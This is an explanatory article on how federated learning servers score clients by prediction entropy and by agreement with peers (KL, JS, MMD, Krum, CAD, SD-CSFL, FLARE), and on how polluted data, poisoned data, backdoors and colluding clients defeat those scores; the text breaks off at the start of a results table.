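# Scoring federated learning clients by prediction confidence and agreement with peers, and how corrupted data defeats the scores

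## What is a federated client, and why would a server score it?

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), for work on mobile phones at Google. Each phone is a client, a participant that trains on its own private data, such as photos and typed messages, which stay on the phone. A server coordinates the clients and combines what they send. Clients can also be institutions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Federated Learning* (2025), distinguishes federations of many personal devices from federations of a few hospitals or banks, each with a large dataset.

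The server never sees the clients' data, so it can check only the messages they send, and some clients will have bad data or bad intentions. One response is to give every client a trust score, a number that decides how much its contribution counts. Many such scores depend on how confident a client's predictions are and how much they differ from other clients' predictions. Researchers measure confidence by output entropy (the spread of the predicted probabilities) and difference by a divergence between probability distributions. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, compared 14 federated learning platforms and simulators. All of them list some technique for protecting the privacy of clients' data, but only three list a safeguard against malicious clients.

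### One round, with parameters and with predictions

Training proceeds in rounds. In federated averaging, or FedAvg, the procedure that McMahan and colleagues proposed, the server starts a round by picking a random fraction of the clients, a tenth in most of their experiments. It sends them the current parameters $w_t$, the numbers that determine what the model computes. Client $k$ makes one or more passes over its own $n_k$ examples, adjusts the parameters by gradient descent, and returns the result $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes a weighted average,

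$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples on all the chosen clients together, and the next round begins.

The weight $n_k/n$ depends on how many examples a client has, not on their quality. A hospital with ten thousand mislabelled scans gets ten times the weight of one with a thousand correctly labelled scans. A dishonest client can do far more damage, as Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024) show in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*. If ten clients have equal weight and nine of them send the value 1 for some parameter, the tenth can make the average 5 by sending 10 × 5 − 9 = 41. The same calculation works for every parameter at once, so a single client that knows the other messages can set the shared model's parameters to any values it chooses.

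Federated distillation replaces parameters with predictions. A classifier first produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities:

$$q_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}.$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The result is a probability vector, a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one.

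In the version that *Who to Trust?* (Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues, 2025) describes, each client first trains on its private labelled data. It then runs its model on a shared set of unlabelled inputs, the probe data, and sends the server one probability vector per input. The server combines the vectors for each input, in the simplest case by averaging them, and sends the results back. Each client finishes the round by training on the probe data with those results as labels. Roux and colleagues study a variant, FedDistill, in which the server trains its own model on the averages and broadcasts that model's parameters.

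Clients that share predictions need to agree only on the list of classes, so a phone and a hospital workstation can run different models. The messages are also small. For one text classification task, Kovalchuk and colleagues put the traffic at about 2 MB per client over 25 rounds, against 172 MB over 5 rounds for a method that exchanges parameters. A client that sends probabilities also has limited influence on the average, since no entry can exceed one. The main advantage for scoring is that the server can compare clients' predictions directly, because they cover the same examples in the same format.

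### Honest clients with different data

Clients' data are usually non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), meaning that their distribution differs from client to client. The photos on one person's phone, for example, do not represent the population's photos. McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case by sorting MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, by digit. They cut the sorted images into 200 blocks and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so most clients had images of only two digits. With one setting of FedAvg, a small image model took 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on shuffled data and 229 on the sorted data.

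In federated distillation, a client trained only on cats and trucks must still return a probability vector for a ship, and a plain average gives its guess the same weight as the prediction of a client trained on many ships. Kovalchuk and colleagues measured the effect with 20 clients on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Plain averaging reached a test accuracy of 75.4% when each client had nine of the classes, but only 21.7% when each had two. This drop occurred without wrong labels or malicious clients, which is reason enough for a server to use weights that vary with the client, and preferably with the input as well.

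### Four kinds of corruption

Polluted data are corrupted unintentionally. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a user who accidentally marks an app's recommendation as irrelevant, which creates a wrong label. *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (2025) calls it nearly impossible to ensure that every client's data have clean labels, because careful annotation is expensive and clients gain little from it. The error rate also varies between clients because they collect their labels in different ways.

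Poisoned data are corrupted on purpose. The simplest method is label flipping. For example, an attacker might label all its images of the digit 1 as 7 and then train as usual. More careful attackers leave the labels alone and alter the inputs slightly, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls clean-label poisoning. Poisoning can look exactly like pollution, because a malicious client may simply supply a dataset full of label noise (*Tackling Noisy Clients in Federated Learning with End-to-end Label Correction*, 2024). The server can't determine intent from such a dataset. Intent hardly matters in the current round, but it matters later because an attacker who notices a falling score can change tactics, while a careless annotator keeps making the same mistakes.

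In model poisoning, a client manipulates the message it sends directly instead of corrupting its training data. The client that sent 41 in the example above did not need to train anything. In federated distillation, a client can do the same by making up probability vectors. Since poisoned data also change the message, Kairouz and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning. They conjecture that model poisoning is strictly stronger, though they knew of no formal proof.

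A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In an example from Kairouz and colleagues, an attacker adds a small visual mark to training images of green cars and labels them as birds. The trained model recognises cars normally unless a picture of a green car contains the mark. Attackers can plant a backdoor through data or through a manipulated message. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that deep networks can memorise poisoned samples while still performing well on clean ones. If no probe input contains the trigger, a client with a backdoor can give the same answers as an honest one, so a score that depends on probe data can miss it.

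The worst case in the literature is the Byzantine client, which may send anything. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, in *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), counts dropping out, faking messages, impersonating another party and submitting poisoned data as Byzantine failures.

### Where the score comes from, and whom to believe

The server can compute a score from predictions that clients upload, but it then has to accept those predictions as given, and a client can make up numbers that no model produced. This is less of a problem in pure distillation, where clients affect the shared model only through the uploaded prediction vectors, which are also what the server scores. The problem is serious in mixed schemes where clients also send parameters, because a client can earn a good score with sensible predictions while sending damaging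 parameters.

Alternatively, clients upload their models and the server runs each one on the probe data, so clients cannot misreport predictions. The server still has to assume that a model that behaves well on the probe data behaves well elsewhere, which is false for a backdoored model. Clients must also trust the server with their individual models, from which its operator may be able to infer something about the training data. Many designs therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' messages. Kairouz and colleagues describe the resulting conflict between privacy and defence, since the protocol hides the individual messages that a defence would need to inspect.

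Clients can also score each other. The EDPS describes federations with no server, in which clients exchange parameters directly, so each has to decide for itself whose to use. A client can test the parameters it receives on its own private labelled data, which a server usually lacks. But if clients share their ratings, they have to trust the raters. An attacker can then pose as many clients, which *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes as a Sybil attack, and have the false clients rate each other highly.

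Finally, a client can supply the evidence about its own reliability. In the method of Kovalchuk and colleagues, each client sets aside a fifth of its private data, fits a statistical model to the logits its classifier produces on that data, and uploads this model along with its predictions. A prediction gets more weight when its logits look typical for that client. This suits honest clients whose data lack some classes, the case the method was designed for. But the server must trust both the predictions and the statistical model, because the procedure doesn't check the model against the client's data.

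All of these scores rate a single client. An early example is the "reliability score" in *Federated Noisy Client Learning* (2021), which is based on a client's data quality and on how far its local model diverges from the global model. *FederatedTrust* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023) instead computes a "trustworthiness score" for a whole federated model, from more than 30 metrics covering privacy, robustness, fairness, explainability, accountability and federation. A high score is therefore not evidence that any particular client is honest. *FederatedTrust* also uses entropy differently, to measure how unsure an adversary is about which client some data came from.

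### What an attacker knows and controls

A defence depends on its assumptions about the attacker, which vary widely. The weakest attacker controls only its own data. For example, it may be able to tamper with a sensor or a labelling process but not with the training software. A stronger attacker also controls the message its client sends.

Papers differ most on whether the attacker sees other clients' messages. Roux and colleagues assume that attackers can coordinate and can read every honest client's predictions before sending their own, but that they make up less than half of the clients and cannot change identity between rounds. *FLAegis* (2025), a defence against poisoning, assumes that attackers see one another's updates but not those of honest clients. Chen and colleagues consider access to honest updates impractical, partly because an attacker who waits for the slowest honest client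 risks missing the deadline for its own upload. That argument is weaker for attacks on agreement scores in federated distillation. If the server sends the averaged predictions back each round, as in *Who to Trust?*, every client learns the latest consensus on every probe input without intercepting other clients' messages, and that consensus may not change much between rounds.

Chen and colleagues object that many published attacks assume that 20% to 50% of clients are malicious, or that a fixed number of attackers take part in every round. They calculate that if a federation of 100 clients picks ten at random per round, an attacker must compromise 71 clients to have a 99% chance of controlling at least four of the ten. This is a good argument about phones, but it has little bearing on a federation of eight hospitals that all take part in every round, where one bad member is already an eighth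 of the total.

It is also prudent to assume that the attacker knows the scoring rule, since researchers publish their rules and a client that takes part repeatedly can experiment. NIST describes how researchers got past 13 published defences against a related threat, inputs that attackers manipulate after training, by designing attacks around the details of each defence.

### What a good score must do

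A useful trust score must rank corrupted clients below honest ones while still ranking honest clients with unusual data high. The first requirement is not so hard to meet alone, at least when the corruption is heavy and most clients are sound, but meeting both is difficult. Suppose only one hospital in a federation treats a rare disease. Its predictions on scans of that disease will differ from everyone else's and be correct. A server that discounts outliers loses the information it most needed from that hospital. Kairouz and colleagues list this among their open problems, as a long tail of users whom a robust system may mistake for noise.

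The ranking must also stay reliable against attackers who know how the server computes it, though how much this matters depends on the federation. If the only worry is polluted data, an easily fooled score can still work well, because a client with a bad camera is not trying to fool anyone. Once poisoning is possible, success against attackers who ignore the score is weak evidence of its value, because a real attacker would choose its predictions with the score in mind.

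## What does the entropy of a client's predictions reveal?

The simplest trust scores depend only on a client's own predictions, without comparing them with anyone else's. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, which grows as a prediction spreads its probability over more classes. For a probability vector $q$ over $C$ classes it is

$$H(q) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} q_c \log q_c.$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log C$, when all $C$ classes are equally likely. Dividing by $\log C$ gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1, which can be compared across tasks with different numbers of classes. The prediction of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for cat, dog and ship has a normalised entropy of 0.76, while a more confident prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a normalised entropy of 0.10.

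To score client $k$, the server averages over the $M$ probe inputs:

$$\bar H_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{H(q_k(x_m))}{\log C},$$

where $q_k(x_m)$ is the client's prediction for input $x_m$. The order of the two steps matters. A client that confidently sorts the probe images into ten equally common classes has a low average entropy. If the server averaged the predictions first, the result would be nearly uniform and its entropy close to the maximum.

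### What corrupted training does to confidence

Training pushes a classifier's probabilities towards the label frequencies of similar training inputs. Suppose 40% of a client's labels in a ten-class task are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other nine classes. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the right class a probability of 0.6 and each of the others about 0.04, so its normalised entropy is 0.67. With clean labels and clear images, the entropy would be close to zero. Noise in the images can also raise the entropy, because it hides the details that distinguish one class from another.

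Consistent errors don't create this ambiguity. If an attacker labels every image of a 1 as a 7, its model can learn to predict 7 with full confidence. If it relabels only half of the 1s, the model's prediction for a 1 splits evenly between 1 and 7, with a normalised entropy of 0.30, but this adds only 0.03 to the average on probe data with ten equally common digits. An attacker that swaps all ten labels in a fixed pattern can get a model that is as confident as an honest client's and wrong on every image.

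Entropy can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't depend on the correct answer. A prediction of 98% dog has the same entropy whether the picture shows a dog or a cat. Low entropy is evidence of reliability only if the model has good calibration, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the predictions that a calibrated model makes with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. If fewer are correct, the model is overconfident. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts $n$ predictions into groups $B_b$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

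$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_b) - \mathrm{conf}(B_b)\bigr|.$$

A model's confidence can change while its answers stay the same. Multiplying the logits 2, 1 and 0 by three raises the probability of cat from 0.67 to 0.95 and cuts the normalised entropy from 0.76 to 0.19, but the answer is still cat. The server could detect overconfidence by computing the calibration error, but that requires correct labels, which probe data usually lack.

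### Noisy images and wrong labels

In *Different Corruptions, Different Signals*, Scott, Luo and Ho (2026) tested which kinds of bad data entropy reveals. They trained image classifiers in federations of ten clients, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Between two and eight clients had corrupted data. In some runs, these clients had random wrong labels that stayed the same throughout training. In other runs, their images had random noise. The corruption affected 20%, 40% or 60% of each corrupted client's examples.

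In every round, the current shared model made 20 predictions for each of every client's held-out examples. It used Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random part of the network for each prediction, and the researchers averaged their entropies. They also recorded the loss, $-\log q_y$, where $q_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the supplied label $y$. The loss is high when this probability is low, however confident the model is in its prediction.

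Scott and colleagues report the results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted item gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. When they compared examples within the same client, entropy was no better than guessing at detecting wrong labels, with an AUC of 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and 0.50 on SVHN, while loss reached 0.85 and 0.95. For noisy images, entropy did slightly better than loss, with 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and 0.66 on SVHN against 0.64 for loss on both.

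Entropy looks better when it is used to rank whole clients, with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.73 for wrong labels and 0.85 and 0.90 for noisy images. However, some of this separation had nothing to do with corruption. Clients have different classes, and some classes are harder than others, so scores can differ even between clean clients. When the researchers scored the same groups of clients in runs with only clean data, the uncertainty and accuracy measures gave AUCs from 0.36 to 0.67.

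Entropy detected the noisy images, but they slightly raised the shared model's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, probably because the noise worked like the random distortions that engineers often add to training data. Wrong labels on 60% of eight clients' data, however, cut accuracy from 69.7% to 31.1%. Loss became less useful as corruption spread, since the shared model had begun to learn the wrong labels, but loss still had an AUC of 0.70 on CIFAR-10 in that worst case.

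These results apply most directly when a shared model is run on clients' data. A server that scores clients usually does the reverse and runs each client's own model on common probe data. Random label errors should be easier to detect there, for the reason given above, at least when they are frequent. Scott and colleagues point to two methods, FedNed and FedDPSO, that use predictive uncertainty in this way to find clients with around 90% wrong labels. They did not test moderate corruption there, or labels flipped consistently from one class to another, where the case for entropy is weakest.

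### Confidence-Aware Defense

In *Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense*, Li, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024) propose CAD, a method that discards clients with low confidence. They hypothesize that any attack on data or parameters moves a client's model away from its previous state and makes its predictions less certain.

Despite this reasoning, CAD's score is not output entropy. Each client computes the loss $L_j$ on every one of its own training examples and converts it into a confidence

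$$\sigma_j = \exp\!\left(-W\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\max\!\left(-\tfrac{2}{e},\ \frac{L_j-\log C}{\lambda}\right)\right)\right).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant that controls how strongly the loss affects the confidence, and $W$ is the Lambert function, the inverse of $xe^x$. The formula comes from SuperLoss, a training method that gives less weight to examples with high loss. A uniform guess has a loss of $\log C$, which gives a confidence of 1. Higher losses give values below 1, and lower losses give values above 1, up to a limit of $e$, about 2.72.

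For example, a ten-class prediction might assign 0.91 to cat and 0.01 to each of the other classes. With $\lambda$ set to 1, the confidence is 2.72 if the client's label is cat and 0.54 if it is dog, even though the prediction and its entropy are the same in both cases. CAD therefore measures how well a client's model fits that client's labels, whether or not they are correct.

The rest of the procedure has four steps:

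1. Each client averages $\sigma_j$ over its examples and sends the average to the server along with its model.
2. The server rescales the averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1: $s_i = (\sigma_i - \min\sigma)/(\max\sigma - \min\sigma)$.
3. It divides the clients into two groups with k-means clustering, which places two centres so that the scores lie as close as possible to their nearest centre. Clients nearer the lower centre count as malicious, and the server discards their models.
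4. It averages the remaining models, with more weight for clients that have more data and higher confidence.

The last step of the published formulas uses the number of examples $n_i$ twice, which makes the final weight proportional to $s_i n_i^2$. For the same $s_i$, a client with twice as much data gets four times the weight.

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues simulated 50 clients with non-IID shares of CIFAR-10 and made 25%, 50% or 75% of them malicious. They tested four attacks. In label shuffling, attackers randomly reassign the labels in their data. In the other three, they manipulate their model updates. "Little is Enough" attackers send the mean of the honest updates plus a small multiple of their standard deviation. Min-Max limits the malicious update's distance from any honest update to the largest distance between two honest updates, and Min-Sum sets a similar limit on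 the sum of squared distances. The table shows the shared model's accuracy in per cent when attackers know the honest updates, with each cell listing plain FedAvg, the best of five rival defences, and CAD.

| Attack | 25% malicious | 50% malicious | 75% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Max | 55.4 / 69.2 / 69.9 | 19.0 / 23.6 / 64.0 | 16.7 / 20.1 / 57.0 |
| Min-Sum | 49.4 / 69.0 / 69.9 | 21.4 / 48.3 / 64.8 | 17.8 / 19.4 / 56.9 |
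| Little is Enough | 49.8 / 69.1 / 69.7 | 12.9 / 23.2 / 64.4 | 10.6 / 16.1 / 56.8 |
| Label shuffling | 68.3 / 68.9 / 69.4 | 62.9 / 63.0 / 64.3 | 50.5 / 54.4 / 57.7 |

CAD's accuracy hardly varies from one attack to another, as one would expect if the server removed nearly all the attackers and trained on the remaining clients. Li and colleagues give detection rates only as curves, for label shuffling and "Little is Enough" with 25% and 50% malicious clients. In these tests, CAD catches a high share of attackers and wrongly flags a low share of honest clients within a few rounds. CAD also keeps working when most clients are malicious, which is rare among defences. Rules that remove outliers need an honest majority, whereas CAD always treats the more confident group as the honest one.

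CAD's advantage is much smaller for corrupted data than for manipulated updates. When half of the clients shuffled their labels, the damage was so small that CAD improved on FedAvg by only 1.4 points. Shuffled labels are also the easiest label corruption to detect with this score, since a model can fit them only by memorising each one. A client that labels every 1 as a 7 gives its model a pattern as easy to learn as the correct one, so the model's loss would be low and its confidence high. The experiments did not include this attack.

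A more basic problem is that the clustering always flags someone. Suppose five honest hospitals have average confidences of 2.40, 2.41, 2.42, 2.50 and 2.51. Rescaling stretches these to 0, 0.09, 0.18, 0.91 and 1, and the server discards the first three hospitals as malicious. The differences might simply come from older scanners. At least a quarter of the clients were malicious in every experiment, so the results are little guide to how often this would happen in an honest federation.

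The simulated attackers also reported their confidence honestly. In the model poisoning experiments, each malicious client ran inference on its training data and sent the server the resulting confidence. A real attacker could send a higher value, since the server never checks it. The results therefore show that these attacks lower the confidence of the attackers' models, but not that a server could detect the drop.

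The journal version, *Mitigating malicious model fusion in federated learning via confidence-aware defense* (Li, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2026), tests attackers who know the honest clients' updates, but none who adapt to CAD. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could alter their updates or confidence scores to resemble honest clients, and leave tests of such attackers to future work. They also concede that a fixed division into two groups may miss clients that poison only part of their data or behave honestly in some rounds.

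### Entropy on synthetic images

The server can avoid relying on self-reported scores by computing the scores itself. In *SD-CSFL*, which Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues presented at the WACV computer vision conference in 2026, clients upload their models and the server runs each one on synthetic probe images. The researchers made these images with the image generator Stable Diffusion and used 14,523 for CIFAR-10 and 20,475 for Birds-525, a dataset of 525 bird species. They asked for an artistic style with bold brushstrokes because they expected honest models to have stable entropy on such images and manipulated models not to. The server samples the classes evenly so that a common class doesn't dominate the score.

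Each client's score is the unnormalised Shannon entropy of its predictions, averaged over these images. The server chooses a false-positive budget $\delta$ and keeps clients whose scores lie between the $\delta/2$ and $1-\delta/2$ quantiles of that round's scores. A very low entropy is therefore as suspicious as a very high one, which makes sense because some backdoored models are unusually confident. Rejected clients receive either no shared model or a slightly noisy copy until a later score falls between those quantiles.

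Alharbi and colleagues justify the band with conformal prediction, statistical methods that give guarantees without assuming a particular distribution. If the honest clients' scores are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the clients would not change the scores' joint distribution, the rate at which the server rejects honest clients should be at most $\delta$.

This guarantee is weak in the experiments, which use $\delta = 0.60$ and so permit the server to reject 60% of honest clients. In a federation of 30 honest clients, the rule discards 18 in every round. Clients whose data differ persistently are also not exchangeable, so the same hospital could repeatedly fall outside the band.

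The guarantee also requires the percentiles to be computed from honest clients' scores only, but the server uses every client's score. If 12 of 30 clients were malicious and had the 12 middle scores, the server would keep those 12 and reject every honest client.

With 40% of clients malicious on CIFAR-10, Alharbi and colleagues report that the server caught every attacker at $\delta = 0.60$ and wrongly rejected 17% of honest clients, or 20% when the clients' data differed more. At $\delta = 0.25$, they report that it caught 75% of attackers and wrongly rejected 8% of honest clients when the data differed less. The figures for $\delta = 0.25$ are impossible under the published rule, which rejects about a quarter of all clients at that setting, because 75% of the attackers is already 30% of all clients.

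Perfect detection at $\delta = 0.60$ raises a similar difficulty. The paper argues that several attacks raise entropy. If all 12 attackers had the highest scores among 30 clients, the upper threshold would remove nine of them and leave three inside the band. With 18 attackers, the server would keep nine of them and only three honest clients. The code may work differently from the description, but until someone resolves the discrepancy, the detection rates are weak evidence for the method.

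The researchers also tested the shared model directly with 20%, 40% and 60% of 30 clients malicious, using two attacks that manipulate updates and three that plant backdoors. On CIFAR-10 and Birds-525, SD-CSFL kept accuracy higher than the rival defences and let fewer backdoors succeed. The main reported gains are up to 35% better detection of manipulated updates and an 80% reduction in backdoor success. The Birds-525 comparison left out several rivals because they were unstable on that dataset even without attacks. The artistic style of the server's synthetic probe images lowered accuracy slightly compared with using real CIFAR-10 images.

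The defence was less effective when data differed more between clients. Alharbi's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Robust Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Malicious Attacks*, tested SD-CSFL against A3FL, a backdoor attack that keeps refining its trigger during training. With strongly non-IID data, the backdoor worked on fewer than 20% of triggered images when 20% of clients were malicious, about 40% when 40% were, and up to about 60% when 60% were. The 40% success rate is hard to reconcile with the perfect detection reported for the same share of malicious clients and the same degree of difference between clients' data.

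Alharbi assumes attackers work independently and don't know the honest clients' updates. The five attacks were built to evade other defences, and none is designed to keep a model's entropy inside the accepted band.

### Entropy as a weight

A server can also use entropy to adjust clients' weights without excluding anyone. *Uncertainty-Aware Federated Learning for Infant Movement Analysis* (Ho, 2026) tests this on a medical task with no attackers. The model uses the positions of 15 body joints over five seconds to detect whether an infant makes the small "fidgety" movements typical of healthy development. Their absence is an early sign of cerebral palsy. Ho divided 1,346 clips from 36 infants among three simulated hospitals.

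Each hospital measures the average entropy $H_i$ of its own model on held-out local data, using Monte Carlo dropout, and reports it to the server. The server then replaces the FedAvg weights with

$$w_i = \frac{n_i/(H_i+\epsilon)}{\sum_j n_j/(H_j+\epsilon)},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With equal amounts of data, a hospital with half the entropy gets almost twice the weight. A variant adds the validation loss $L_i$ and makes the weight proportional to $n_i/(1+0.25(L_i+H_i))$. This changes the weights much less. Entropies of 0.05 and 0.10, for example, produce a difference of only about 1% if the losses are equal.

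The gains were small and inconsistent. Ho tested three ways of dividing the infants among the hospitals. Entropy weighting raised accuracy from 85.3% to 86.3% in one and from 85.7% to 86.0% in another, but lowered it from 85.6% to 85.0% in the third. The variant with validation loss beat FedAvg in two of the three, by at most about one point. The experiment had three hospitals and 36 infants, and its results were averaged over three random seeds, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. All the infants were developing typically, and no hospital had corrupted data, so the experiment tests whether entropy helps to combine honest clients, not whether it identifies bad ones.

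The same experiment also shows overconfidence. When each hospital trained alone, accuracy was only 77% to 79%, at least about seven points below FedAvg. Yet the average uncertainty of these models was lower than that of the federated ones in all three divisions, although their median uncertainty was higher. Ho warns that a model with low entropy may be overconfident and wrong on unfamiliar data, and proposes adding calibration measures. A hospital could compute these on its own labelled data, but they would show only whether the model's confidence was justified on patients like that hospital's.

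## What does distance from other clients' predictions reveal?

A client trained to classify every dog as a cat can be as confident as one trained on correct labels, so entropy doesn't reveal the error. But its predictions differ from those of correctly trained clients, and the server can detect that difference without knowing the correct labels. This requires a measure of distance between two clients' predictions and a rule for combining each client's distances into a single score.

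### Four measures of distance

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability vectors $p$ and $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

The divergence is zero when the vectors are equal and grows when $p$ gives substantial probability to a class to which $q$ gives little. It also depends on the order of the vectors. For example, a hesitant prediction might give cat, dog and ship probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and a confident one might give them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.71 if the hesitant prediction comes first and 0.32 if it comes second.

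If $q$ gives zero probability to a class that has nonzero probability under $p$, the divergence is infinite. One malicious client could therefore give every honest client an infinite average distance by sending exact zeros. The server can replace zeros with a tiny number, but the size of that number affects the scores.

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each vector with their average, $m=(p+q)/2$:

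$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m).$$

JS divergence is symmetric. It never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, so a single probe input can't dominate a client's score. The two predictions above, which both favour cat, have a JS divergence of 0.10. If one client gives 98% to cat and another gives 98% to dog, with 1% for each remaining class, the divergence is 0.63.

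Cosine similarity, $a\cdot b/(\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert)$, measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their length. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The logits 2, 1, 0 and 6, 3, 0 have a similarity of 1, even though the second set gives a much more confident prediction. Cosine similarity can also be low for logits that give identical predictions. Subtracting 10 from each of 2, 1 and 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the old and new logits have a similarity of −0.71. A server that compares logits this way should first subtract each vector's mean.

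Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of vectors, such as everything that two models produce on the probe data. It uses a kernel $k(a,b)$, a function that is close to 1 for similar vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. In its squared form, it is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(R_i,R_j)=\bar k(R_i,R_i)+\bar k(R_j,R_j)-2\,\bar k(R_i,R_j),$$

where $\bar k$ is the average over pairs of vectors from the two sets. The result is large when vectors resemble others from their own set more than those from the other set.

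MMD does not depend on which input produced which vector. Suppose the probe data contain equal numbers of images from ten classes, and an attacker has trained its model with all ten labels swapped in a fixed pattern. If the models are confident, the attacker and an honest client return nearly the same collection of vectors in a different order. Their MMD is close to zero, although they disagree on every image. KL and JS divergence are calculated input by input, so they would be large.

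### From many distances to one score

The server can arrange the $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise distances between $K$ clients in a matrix. The simplest score is a client's mean distance to all the others, but the server can also use only the nearest few. Krum does this to choose among parameter updates. With $f$ attackers among the $K$ clients, it selects the update closest to its $K-f-2$ nearest neighbours, as *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) describes. The same calculation works for distances between predictions.

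The server can also measure each client's distance to a consensus, such as the median probability for each class, instead of computing the full matrix. For 1,000 clients, this takes 1,000 comparisons rather than 499,500. For ten clients, it takes 10 rather than 45, so the difference hardly matters.

The server can also count neighbours, as the 2022 defence FLARE does. For every client, the server finds the half of the federation closest to that client and gives each member of that half a vote. A 2025 reputation method also called FLARE is unrelated.

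These summaries tolerate different numbers of attackers. Suppose a federation has ten clients, and any two honest ones are 0.3 apart. The attackers collude by sending identical predictions, which are 0.5 from those of every honest client. Each cell below gives the honest clients' score first and the colluders' second. Krum's score is the sum of squared distances to the nearest neighbours, with $f$ set to the true number of colluders. A lower distance or a higher vote count means a client is trusted more.

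| Colluders among ten clients | Mean distance to all | Krum's score | Average votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.75 | 6.3 / 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.39 / 0.33 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 6.3 / 3.0 |
| 6 | 0.43 / 0.22 | 0.18 / 0.00 | 3.0 / 6.3 |

With four colluders, the mean distance and Krum's score rank the colluders above the honest clients, because the zero distances among colluders outweigh their distance from everyone else. Votes still rank the honest clients higher, since each colluder can get only three votes from the others. The median for each class stays within the range of the honest predictions, though the colluders can push it towards the edge. With six colluders, the mean distance, Krum's score and votes all rank the colluders higher. A median consensus also fails, because the median becomes the colluders' own prediction and their distance from it is zero.

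### FLARE

*FLARE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) applies this voting rule to uploaded models. It compares their penultimate-layer representations, the vectors a network computes just before its final layer turns them into class probabilities. The server needs the models themselves to obtain these representations, so the method doesn't work with prediction vectors alone.

This layer is used because an attacker can keep a model's parameters close to honest ones while changing its behaviour. Wang and colleagues prove that for two models with the same final layer, the difference between predictions is at most a constant times the difference between representations. Similar representations therefore guarantee similar predictions. The reverse is not true, so comparing representations can reveal differences that don't show in the predictions.

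In each round, the server does the following:

1. It runs every uploaded model on a small set of clean probe inputs, ten images from a single class in the main experiments, and records the representations, which have 128 numbers each.
2. It calculates the MMD between the representations of every pair of models.
3. It finds the nearest 50% of models for each client and counts how often each client $i$ appears among the others' neighbours. This count is $v_i$.
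4. It converts the counts into trust weights, $S_i=e^{v_i/\tau}/\sum_j e^{v_j/\tau}$, and adds the weighted updates to the shared model.

Wang and colleagues considered using each client's mean MMD, but rejected it because colluders with nearly identical models would lower each other's mean. They set $\tau$ to 1, so one extra vote multiplies a client's weight by 2.7, and four extra votes multiply it by 55. If the honest clients received equal numbers of votes, the four colluders in the example would get about 2% of the total weight, while six colluders would get about 98%.

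The weights don't depend on how much data a client has, so a malicious client can't gain influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset, which *BackFed* (2025) points out is possible in FedAvg. An honest client also gets no extra weight for having more data.

Wang and colleagues plot each client's average MMD to the other models over 20 rounds on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothes. They find that the measure separates the malicious client's poisoned model well from the honest clients' clean ones. They don't give a single figure for the gap, so the effect on the shared model is easier to assess.

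In the backdoor tests, one of ten clients was malicious. One type of backdoor used a feature already present in some images, for example by teaching the model to classify striped clothes as sweaters. The attacker trained its model to learn the backdoor, stay accurate on clean data and remain close to the average honest update. Wang and colleagues used two versions of this attack, one designed against Krum and the other against a defence that takes the median of each parameter. The table gives the percentage of targeted images on which the backdoor worked, with the attack designed against Krum first. Kather is a set of microscope images of colorectal tissue. FLTrust is a defence in which the server trains on its own clean data and scores clients by the cosine similarity between their updates and the server's.

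| Dataset | FedAvg | Krum | FLTrust | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
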